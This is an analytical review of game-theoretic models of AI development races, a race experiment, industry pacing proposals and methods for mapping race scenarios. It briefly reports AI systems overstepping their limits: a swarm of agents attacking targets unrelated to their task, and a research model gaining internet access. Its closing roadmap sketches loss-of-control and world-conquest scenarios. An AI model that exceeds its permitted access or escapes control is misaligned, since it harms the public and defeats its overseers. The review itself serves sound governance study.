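In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. So if two teams with enmity 1 know that they are equally capable, both drop to zero safety and a disaster is certain. Suppose instead that luck plays a part, and a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins only 60% of the time. If the odds follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, each team settles on a safety level of about 0.5, because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory and is therefore worth less.

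*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies races between states in which luck matters to varying degrees. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. States that learn about their rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. The warning against sharing information therefore applies specifically to decisive races, and nobody knows how decisive the race to AGI is.

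The Armstrong model also bases the chance of disaster on the winner's safety alone. But losers may keep building, and their systems could be dangerous too. If the chance of disaster depended equally on both teams' precautions, then with no information and with µ and e both 1, each team's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%. Safety would fall because cutting it would help a team in the race as much as before, but would add only half as much to the risk of disaster if that team won.

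Models built differently also support the finding about the number of teams. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk. In Gan's model, too, each lab races harder when there are more labs.

Gan concludes that if every lab published its capabilities findings at once, the labs would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. This seems to contradict Armstrong's conclusion about openness, but the two papers consider different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model a team learns how capable its rival is, while in Gan's it gets the rival's methods, so nobody can pull ahead by hurrying. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this ideal because it comes late, leaves some research out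 and helps foreign rivals.

Finally, the teams in Armstrong's model choose once, whereas in models such as Fudenberg and Koh's, rivals can answer each other over time.

### Why an actor might rush ahead at a loss

In the Armstrong model, a team's expected payoff is never negative, because the worst outcome, disaster, has a payoff of 0. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), first posted in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region*, considers two countries that may rush ahead even when they expect a loss.

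Each country can deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability π. If it fails, both countries lose D. If it works, the country that deployed first keeps most of the value and the other gets a share S. Their expected payoffs are:

- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position is better. If the follower gets nothing, leading beats following whenever V is more than I/π. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V is more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region.

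Suppose the cost of deploying is 1, the chance of safety is one half, each country loses 10 in a catastrophe and the AGI is worth 6. The leader expects to lose 3 and the follower 5, so each would rather lead. If each country loses 100 in a catastrophe instead, the leader expects to lose 48 and the follower 50, so leading is still better by 2. The lower threshold stays at 2, but the upper one rises from 12 to 102, so a worse catastrophe makes the suicide region larger. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

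A competitor has more to gain from leading if it believes it is safer than its rival. If a country puts its own chance of safety at 60% and its rival's at 50%, it gains an extra 0.1 × D from leading, which is 1 when D is 10 and 10 when D is 100. Tan calls this the saviour premium. The competitors most worried about catastrophe may therefore hurry the most, even though they can't all be right that they are the safest.

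Tan's result depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that when a country waits, its rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of failure. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

Suppose instead that the rival might also wait, in which case both countries get 0 for now. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10, rushing has an expected loss of 3, and waiting has an expected loss of 5 times the chance that the rival deploys. Rushing is then better only if that chance is above 60%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the chance has to be above 96%. So a larger catastrophe does strongly deter rushing, unless a government is almost certain that its rival is about to deploy.

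Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give states the option of pausing to make their systems safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that pauses and wins has none. A safe win is worth 1, and the cost of a catastrophe can be greater than that. Take two equally capable states that would gain nothing from a rival's victory, at the lower of the paper's two settings for technological uncertainty. By its formulas:

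- if a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, both race
- between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause
- above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does

The cost of catastrophe matters here because pausing lowers the chance that it happens. In Tan's model, waiting just lets the rival cause it.

A large lead can make the two states choose differently. If one is ahead by 0.2 and the harm from a catastrophe is set at 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The follower races, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It would pause too only if the harm were above about 3.6. A government that knows it is ahead should therefore worry about what a desperate follower might do, even if it runs its own programme carefully.

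Companies could also race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens when the market exceeds a critical size.

Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. The first is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. Removing the suicide region completely would take a deposit of twice D, which Tan admits is impossible for a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would still help. The second is an agreement to share the prize. In the example with D at 10, guaranteeing the follower about 45% of the value would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two countries together. However, once the leader had won, there might be nobody able to make it keep that promise.

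### What people did in a race game

All these models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests how people behave, using the choices of 338 of the 471 people recruited online.

Participants played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

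Unsafe moves raised a player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from the race. A player who made only unsafe moves faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who made unsafe moves half the time faced a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

A little recklessness raises a player's expected score in this game. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe expect 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright and expects about 103 points in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group. This may partly explain why the higher maximum risk made so little difference.

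| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Average share of unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, also did not predict how often they played unsafe.

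The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members played unsafe more often, but this is weak evidence that the lower risk was the cause. About 69% of that group were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups after the first round were no longer statistically significant.

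The other findings came from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. The clearest was that an unsafe move by an opponent roughly doubled the odds that a player would play unsafe in the next round. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to an unsafe move. This result was only just significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048, where the usual cut-off is 0.05) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). It also did not hold for players whose own last move had been unsafe. The authors warn that none of these patterns proves cause and effect.

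The experiment's biggest limitation is that recklessness put only the winner's own earnings at risk, whereas a catastrophe from powerful AI could hurt everyone. People might be more careful if their recklessness could hurt others, or less careful if they had to bear only part of the harm. The experiment can't show which. It also can't test Tan's argument, which depends on both sides suffering the same loss.

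Every participant also had a rival, so there is no comparison with people who developed the technology alone. The results suggest that unsafe moves can spread from one competitor to another, but they don't show how much of the recklessness came from competition.

Replacing people with AI models does not solve these problems. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven AI models as players. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate their expected earnings. Changing only how they had to give their answers could also change their later moves.

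### Questions to ask about real actors

Each input to these models corresponds to a question an analyst can ask, even though nobody can look up a company's enmity or the value of µ.

| Input | Question about a real actor | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | If it took every precaution its safety staff wanted, would anyone overtake it? | Its lead in months, divided by the months those precautions would take |
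| Enmity | What chance of disaster would it accept to stop this particular rival from winning safely? | Confidential interviews, and whether it shares safety methods with that rival |
| Importance of capability (µ) | How much time could it save by skipping tests, compared with the usual gaps between developers? | Test schedules and past release dates |
| Number of teams | How many others could finish first if it slowed down? | The actor table, leaving out developers too far behind |
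| Information | What does it know about its rivals' unreleased models? | Published results, staff who have changed jobs, intelligence reports |
| Luck | How often does the developer that is ahead reach the next advance first? | The history of earlier advances |
| Second prize | What would it still have if it came second? | Contracts, market share and any agreement to share benefits |
| Shared harm | Would a failure hurt it as much as its rivals, and does it believe so? | Its risk assessments, compared with what it spends on precautions |
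| Rival's next move | If it waited, how likely is it that its rival would go ahead anyway? | The rival's behaviour after earlier delays |

The risk an actor will accept can depend on the rival. An American company might accept a small risk to beat another American company and a much larger one to beat a Chinese company. The analyst therefore needs to know who is in second place and how they feel about the leader.

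Suppose a company is one month ahead and full precautions would take five months, which makes its lead 0.2 on the model's scale. If the follower's enmity is also 0.2, the leader can take full precautions. If it is 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. The model leaves out luck and much else, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they are useful for deciding what to find out next. When the lead is this short, learning how the follower would feel about losing may be more useful than measuring the lead to the nearest week.

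Faster safety testing would reduce the risk in the same example. If better methods shorten the precautions from five months to two and a half, the one-month lead becomes 0.4 on the model's scale. At enmity 0.8, the leader's safety then doubles to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 50%, even if the companies trust each other no more than before.

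## When rivals can slow down together

Real developers, unlike the teams in the Armstrong model, can change course every week and respond to what their rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why coordination is hard if everybody wants it.

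The two economists built a model in July 2026 in which a firm that stops can never restart, and another in September in which firms can slow down and speed up as they like. The September model is closer to what companies do now.

### Keeping level with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the September paper by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as possible) at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk depends on the size of that lead. There is no danger if the firm is level with safety or behind it. A pause doesn't remove the risk at once, because the systems already built stay dangerous until safety catches up.

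A firm's profit is proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate, β. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both keep their capability level with safety, which the paper calls pacing, each firm's profit grows at only g(α − β), but there is no danger.

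Suppose that the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, and that the firms discount future profits at a rate r. For each dollar of current yearly profit, starting level with safety, the two futures are worth:

- both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

The hazard works like an extra discount rate, since a firm that may not exist next year cares less about next year's profit. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

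λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If safety advances at half of full speed and racing makes profits grow by 10% a year, this cutoff is a hazard of 5% a year. If the hazard is lower, no agreement to pace can last, because either firm can get at least the value of a race by breaking away.

With α at 30% and β at 20%, a hazard above 5% makes pacing possible but doesn't end the race. A firm that slows to the speed of safety loses (1 − g)α a year in growth. It regains (1 − g)β of that if its rival slows too, and nothing if its rival carries on. So against a rival that always races, a firm in the lead gains by slowing only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 15% a year at these values.

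| Hazard while capability is ahead of safety | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both race |
| 5% to 15% a year | Both race, or both pace |
| Above 15% a year | Both pace |

Between 5% and 15%, the firms face a coordination problem, and the small loss a firm would take by slowing alone can be enough to keep both racing. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a slight lead considers slowing until its rival catches up. If the rival would keep racing regardless, slowing is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit and racing is worth 0.3448. The leader gives up safety for a gain of about 1.5%, although both firms would do better if both paced.

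Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. At a hazard of 8%, the firms would then no longer face a coordination problem, because racing would stop being an equilibrium. Faster profit growth makes pacing harder. If racing made profits grow by 40% a year instead of 10%, with g back at 0.5, pacing would be worthwhile only if the hazard were at least 20%. The leading AI companies may well grow faster than 40% a year for several years, but not forever, which is what the model assumes.

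The firms also have to start pacing early enough. If capability is already far ahead of safety, they would need a long pause, during which profits don't grow and the danger continues. With a hazard of 8% and a discount rate of 15%, the longest pause worth taking is about 2.3 years. If safety needs longer than that to catch up, both firms prefer to keep racing, even though each would have been willing to pace from the beginning.

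### Models that rivals can't see

All of this assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. In practice, developers use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which a model becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed lag. A firm can then pretend to pace while racing in secret, and build a lead before its rival finds out.

An agreement can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. With the same growth rates and discount rate, the paper's formula allows a lag of about six months when the hazard is 5.5% a year, one year at 6%, and three years at 8%. At 15% or more, joint pacing can survive any lag. Real lags are probably months rather than years, so secrecy threatens an agreement most when companies think the danger barely justifies slowing down.

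Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators in each company to report on models before release, which would shorten the lag. A shorter lag wouldn't guarantee restraint, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every level of hazard if there is any lag at all.

### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms advance at the same speed until one of them stops for good. The danger comes only from developing stronger technology, as if there were an unknown safe limit. Once both have stopped, they can keep selling what they have built without further risk.

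If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit. At that limit, the danger of continuing at least offsets the extra profit from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

This reasoning is weaker when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and it still faces the danger the rival is creating. If the average delay is long enough, the firms may still manage to stop together, but racing forever also becomes an equilibrium, and in that case disaster is certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the delay has to average more than 15 years if we read the rates as yearly. With shorter delays, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but the firms overshoot the limit because each would like the other to stop first. They overshoot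 less as the delay gets shorter.

A delay of 15 years sounds easy to beat, but this calculation assumes that each firm knows the other is rational. The paper then allows for a rival that will never stop, which it calls a crazy type. In real life such a rival need not be crazy. It could be a company whose managers think the danger is imaginary. With an average delay of two years, the example gives these results:

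| Each firm's chance of being rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Two rational firms are unlikely to race forever |

If each firm has a 50% chance of being rational, two firms that are in fact rational race forever with a probability of at most 4.4%. These requirements are low, but the example assumes a hazard rate of 100% a year, which gives a one-year race a 63% chance of disaster. Firms in that much danger will take a chance on a partner that may not be rational. At a hazard rate of 60% a year, both firms race until disaster unless each has at least a 38% chance of being rational.

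Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can also make things worse when trust is low. Suppose each firm has about an 8% chance of being rational. If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, two rational firms can agree to stop on the same day, because neither can easily check on the other before acting. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow. A partial monitoring system could therefore do harm that a complete one would not, though only in a narrow range of trust.

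The paper's conclusions also depend on whether the technology stays dangerous after development ends. If it does, a high but steady hazard gives firms no reason to stop, because they face it either way. They stop only if further development would raise the hazard enough.

### What rivals should know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly favour openness. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once. A team that learns it is slightly behind cuts safety to get ahead, and the leader can't respond. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down in return. In the September model, it can also respond when its rival speeds up.

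Knowing who is ahead is therefore most dangerous just before an irreversible decision, such as handing research over to a system that will soon be too capable to control. It is more useful earlier, while companies can still react. News that a rival has stopped a training run is safer to share than a test score, because companies learn less from it about who is ahead and more about whether the rival would match their restraint.

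### What a common rule might gain

Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's papers estimates dates or probabilities for AI. Gan's November 2026 paper puts numbers on a similar problem. In its model, three labs go through a takeoff, the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. One lab wins a large commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three.

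| What the labs do | Share of compute for capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows alone | 0.06%, rivals 35% | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The first row is an input. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the 50% and sets the strength of competition so that racing labs choose it. The other rows follow from the model, so none of the figures is a forecast.

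In a race, a lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a lab wants a reduction of about 8.3% for each month it waits. Under a common rule, the figure is only 0.25%. One of the three labs gets the prize no matter when they arrive, so labs acting together have no reason to hurry, and they also count all the danger that each lab adds.

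If only one of the three labs slows down, cutting its share to the level the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The industry then gains about 27% of the safety it would have gained if the rule had bound all three labs.

The full common rule would nearly halt work on better models. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing would put about $6 million of it into that work. A government might more easily accept a delay of at most one year, but that leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

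The gain from waiting also depends on safety knowledge growing in the meantime. In Gan's model, it grows at half its normal rate even without dedicated computing power. If it did not grow, a slower takeoff would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. The gain is also smaller when the starting danger is lower. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

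Publishing every capability finding immediately has the same effect as a common rule, for two reasons. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research speeds up every other lab. A lab therefore can't advance without adding to the danger everywhere, so it takes the full danger into account. If there were no contest but the labs kept their findings to themselves, they would still use 0.33% of their computing power for capabilities, more than five times the share under a common rule.

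Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's September model allows restraint without government enforcement. The conclusions differ mainly because Gan's labs choose a fixed share and keep to it, so they can't punish a rival that breaks its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can pace for as long as the other does, and both can race forever if either departs from the plan. How well this threat works in practice depends on how quickly companies notice a breach and whether they would respond with a more dangerous race.

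### How the real proposals compare

Judging from the models, the questions to ask about any plan for slowing down are whom it binds, whether it limits speed, and how rivals could tell that a company was keeping to it.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Limit on speed | How rivals could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry self-regulation, 2018 | Companies that join | Members agree not to race | Inspections |
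| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July 2026 | Nobody | None yet | With tools still to be built |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | OpenAI | Temporary stops | OpenAI's own statements |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | None | Outside auditors, with no duty to publish |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Frontier developers | A wait before a new model helps to build the next | Evaluators inside each company |

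#### Industry self-regulation

Worley's *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* (2018) proposes that AI developers set up a body like those that doctors and lawyers use to police their own professions. It could inspect members, fine them, share discoveries among them and require the shutdown of an AGI that a member had built by cheating.

In Worley's example, two companies each spend $1 trillion to develop AGI for a market worth $4 trillion. If they cooperate and finish together, each makes a profit of $1 trillion. If one secretly races, it makes a profit of $3 trillion and the other loses its investment. To deter racing, the penalty therefore has to be more than $2 trillion, or more than $4 trillion if inspectors catch only half of the cheats.

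Few companies could pay that. Forced shutdown is a stronger penalty because it removes the prize, but a voluntary body would probably need a government to carry it out. Worley acknowledges that some of these measures may need state enforcement, and that militaries might also be racing. Sharing discoveries may be the most promising measure because it reduces the reward for cheating and doesn't require anyone to collect a fine.

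#### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. It does not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Its signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

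The letter's warning that nobody can slow down alone fits Gan's result on unilateral restraint. Better monitoring tools would let a company notice sooner that a rival had stopped or cheated. But the tools would not change anyone's speed by themselves, and *Racing to Ruin* gives a reason not to leave them half finished. The letter shows rivals that senior people at other companies take the danger seriously, which may raise trust a little. Signing a letter is much easier than delaying a model, so it is weaker evidence of that concern than a pause would be.

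#### OpenAI's pauses

Altman said in July that a breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused again for two weeks in August, and then from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop work when its own systems misbehave, but poor evidence of coordination between rivals. OpenAI was repairing particular failures, and it did not tie the length of its pauses to what anyone else did. Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. Rivals also had to rely mainly on OpenAI's word that it had stopped.

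A short pause may set a company back less than it seems to. If the company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it has almost 5% more after a 12-day break than before. That makes brief pauses easier to agree on, but it also means that some of the time gained for safety is lost once work resumes.

#### Amodei's two plans

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

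Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in the Hugging Face breach a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous AI by studying them. Today's models are much better subjects. In the September model's terms, Amodei is claiming g has risen. This is plausible, since companies now have real incidents to investigate, but nobody has measured how quickly safety knowledge grows, and the value of any slowdown depends on that rate.

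Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

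A fixed wait slows rapid progress more than slow progress. Suppose each generation of models takes 150 days to build and no work happens during the wait. A 75-day wait then cuts the pace to 67% of what it would be without the wait, and a 14-day wait cuts it to 91%. If AI shortens the work on each generation to 30 days, the same waits cut the pace to 29% and 68%. The rule would therefore slow self-improvement most when it was fastest and safety research had the most trouble keeping up. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

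Of these proposals, Amodei's law comes closest to the policy the models support. It would bind every frontier developer under its jurisdiction, limit their speed, and place evaluators inside each company who could notice a breach. The evaluators would help rival companies only if their findings reached those companies quickly. A national law would also leave foreign developers free to race, and Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

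Anthropic's own measures are much weaker than the law it wants, as one would expect from a company that fears its rivals will not follow. They are still a better signal than a promise, because a company gives something up when it delays a model. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which weakly suggests that investors were not alarmed.

Companies that want to slow down together before a law exists may face obstacles under competition law. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. But an agreement between competitors to hold back their most profitable products could look like a cartel, and uncertainty about the law already discourages companies from working together on safety. Clear legal permission to agree on the pace of research, but not on prices or sales, would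 remove one reason not to try.

#### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Each promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. According to Reuters, the White House said in December that the internal teams and auditors must be in place by the end of that month and that minimum standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027.

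The accord has deadlines for oversight but no limit on speed and no penalties, so Gan finds that it would not slow the race. It could still make the race less dangerous if it led companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% of computing power to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Labs that feel safer race harder, raising their capability share from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the benefit. With the same amount of safety work and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

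Fudenberg and Koh's September model gives more reason for hope. In it, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms can respond to each other. Auditors could also help by discovering a hidden model months before its release. But the accord does not require them to publish their results, and a finding that stays inside one company can't reassure its competitors. The simplest improvement would be to require each auditor to report when the company starts or pauses a major training run.

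### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that will keep them ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone else may go. Worley similarly worried that self-regulation might turn into a guild and shut out qualified researchers.

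The suspicion is reasonable. Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones, and if every company slows by the same proportion, they still finish in the same order. Amodei's September essay even presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

One reply is that the rules can apply only to the most capable developers. Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that Amodei has wanted fewer hurdles for smaller companies that are not at the frontier. That would protect a start-up making medical software, but it would do less for a company trying to overtake Anthropic, because the rules would apply to it just as it became a serious rival.

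Pacing doesn't have to preserve anyone's lead. In the September model, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits for it or for safety. A law could copy this by limiting how capable an AI system may be until safety tests justify going further, instead of limiting how fast each company improves. Followers could then catch up to the limit, which would mostly hold back the leader. That would answer much of the complaint that pacing protects incumbents, but it would also put more companies at the frontier, and in Gan's model each additional competitor makes the others race harder.

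Karpf's question about who decides would remain. A regulator that depends on the leading company for information and experts could set the limit wherever that company already was. To avoid this, the regulator would need its own evaluators, access to every frontier developer's unreleased models, and the power to set a limit that the leader had already passed.

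## How to build a map of race scenarios

Whether a developer delays for safety depends on how far ahead it is, what it expects its rivals to do and how soon it would notice them doing it. A scenario map puts such questions in order of time. It is a diagram of possible states of the world and the decisions or events that lead from one to the next. An analyst can build one in eight steps:

1. Fix a starting date and choose whose viewpoint the map takes.
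2. List the states of the world the race could be in, such as "one company leads by a year".
3. Attach to each state the actors who could change it and the risk factors present in it.
4. Draw the decisions and events that lead from one state to another.
5. Define the outcomes precisely enough for two people to agree on which one has happened.
6. Give each branch a probability, assuming that the branches before it have already happened.
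7. Mark the warning signs that would show which branch the world is taking.
8. Mark the places where somebody could change the odds, and name that person or body.

Most maps need more than one pass. People who try to put a probability on "AI goes badly" soon find that they mean different things by it and have to go back to step 5.

### Timelines and decision graphs

Afanasjeva and colleagues describe two methods that the AI Roadmap Institute used for its example roadmaps. One is a timeline, in which an arrow runs down the page through a series of states of affairs. Shapes in different colours stand for key actors, their actions and risk factors, and each sits next to the state it influences most. The institute's example covers the safety problem in the years before AGI.

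A timeline works well for step 3 because a group can add actors and risks without first agreeing on how they interact. But a timeline follows a single course of events, so it can't show what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently.

The other method is a graph. Each node is a state of the world, and each link is a decision by a main actor, such as a company, a government or a rogue actor. A state with several links leading out of it is a branch point, where readers can compare choices. The graph gets crowded quickly, though. With two choices at every node, five steps lead to 32 endings unless some of the paths rejoin.

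A graph whose links are all decisions also leaves out events that nobody decides, such as an accident or a failed experiment. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells one story up to a company's largest training run, then gives it two endings, depending on whether the run works. Public reactions can also redirect a race. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues for modelling AI futures as branching paths shaped by public debate, uneven adoption and conflict, though it gives no systematic method for building them.

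A map is more useful if it draws decisions and events differently, because a law or an argument can change a decision directly, while people can only change the odds of an accident or prepare for it. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision* (2016) uses separate symbols for decisions and random variables.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes similar tools that safety engineers use. An event tree starts from something that goes wrong, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backward, using AND and OR gates to show which combinations of failures could cause it.

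For example, a company might lose control of an AI system if it deploys the system too early AND nobody can shut it down. It might deploy too early because a rival is close OR because its managers wrongly think the system is safe. Removing the rival blocks only one route to losing control, while a reliable way to shut the system down blocks both. A decision graph drawn to study rivalry could easily leave this out.

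### GoodAI's map of company C1

GoodAI drew the institute's example of a decision graph before the Prague workshop. It starts when an imaginary company, C1, becomes the first to develop AGI. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) presents a roadmap with three scenarios from the same company's viewpoint. Good outcomes are green, bad ones red and those in between orange.

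In the first scenario, C1 builds AGI while others are still racing, gets anxious, deploys it before making sure it is safe and loses control of it. If the system improves itself too fast for its developers to catch up, the result could be doomsday or a world in which some people merge with the AGI and others are left out. If it improves more slowly, there may be time to recover. In that case, the disruption pushes the affected groups to act, and C1 joins a safety consortium, which brings the technology under control and can rebuild it safely.

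In the second scenario, developers do a lot of safety work but keep most of their research private. They might start cooperating on low-stakes safety problems and gradually form an international body, which GoodAI calls "United AI", to develop safe AGI. If they continue in secret, several AGIs with different owners could appear at about the same time, leading to war between them or to a stable balance like the one after the Second World War. If C1 keeps its monopoly, it could conquer the world, share the benefits, keep them for itself, or leave Earth without anyone noticing.

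The third scenario is a gradual move from narrow AI to AGI. Power shifts more slowly, governments have time to support people who lose their jobs, and a consortium for narrow AI gives developers practice in trusting each other. The outcome again depends on what the creator of AGI wants.

The roadmap usefully shows that different routes can lead to the same outcome, since C1 can reach safe AGI by cooperating early or by recovering from a failure. It also shows that a scenario can continue after a loss of control. The roadmap is also right to treat safety separately from how benefits are shared, because an AGI that works exactly as C1 intends can still produce a very unequal society.

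The map gives no probabilities, so it lists C1's secret departure into space alongside a rushed deployment without indicating which is more likely. It also gives no dates, although the first scenario depends on whether there is time to regain control, and a plan that needs six months won't work if there are only six days.

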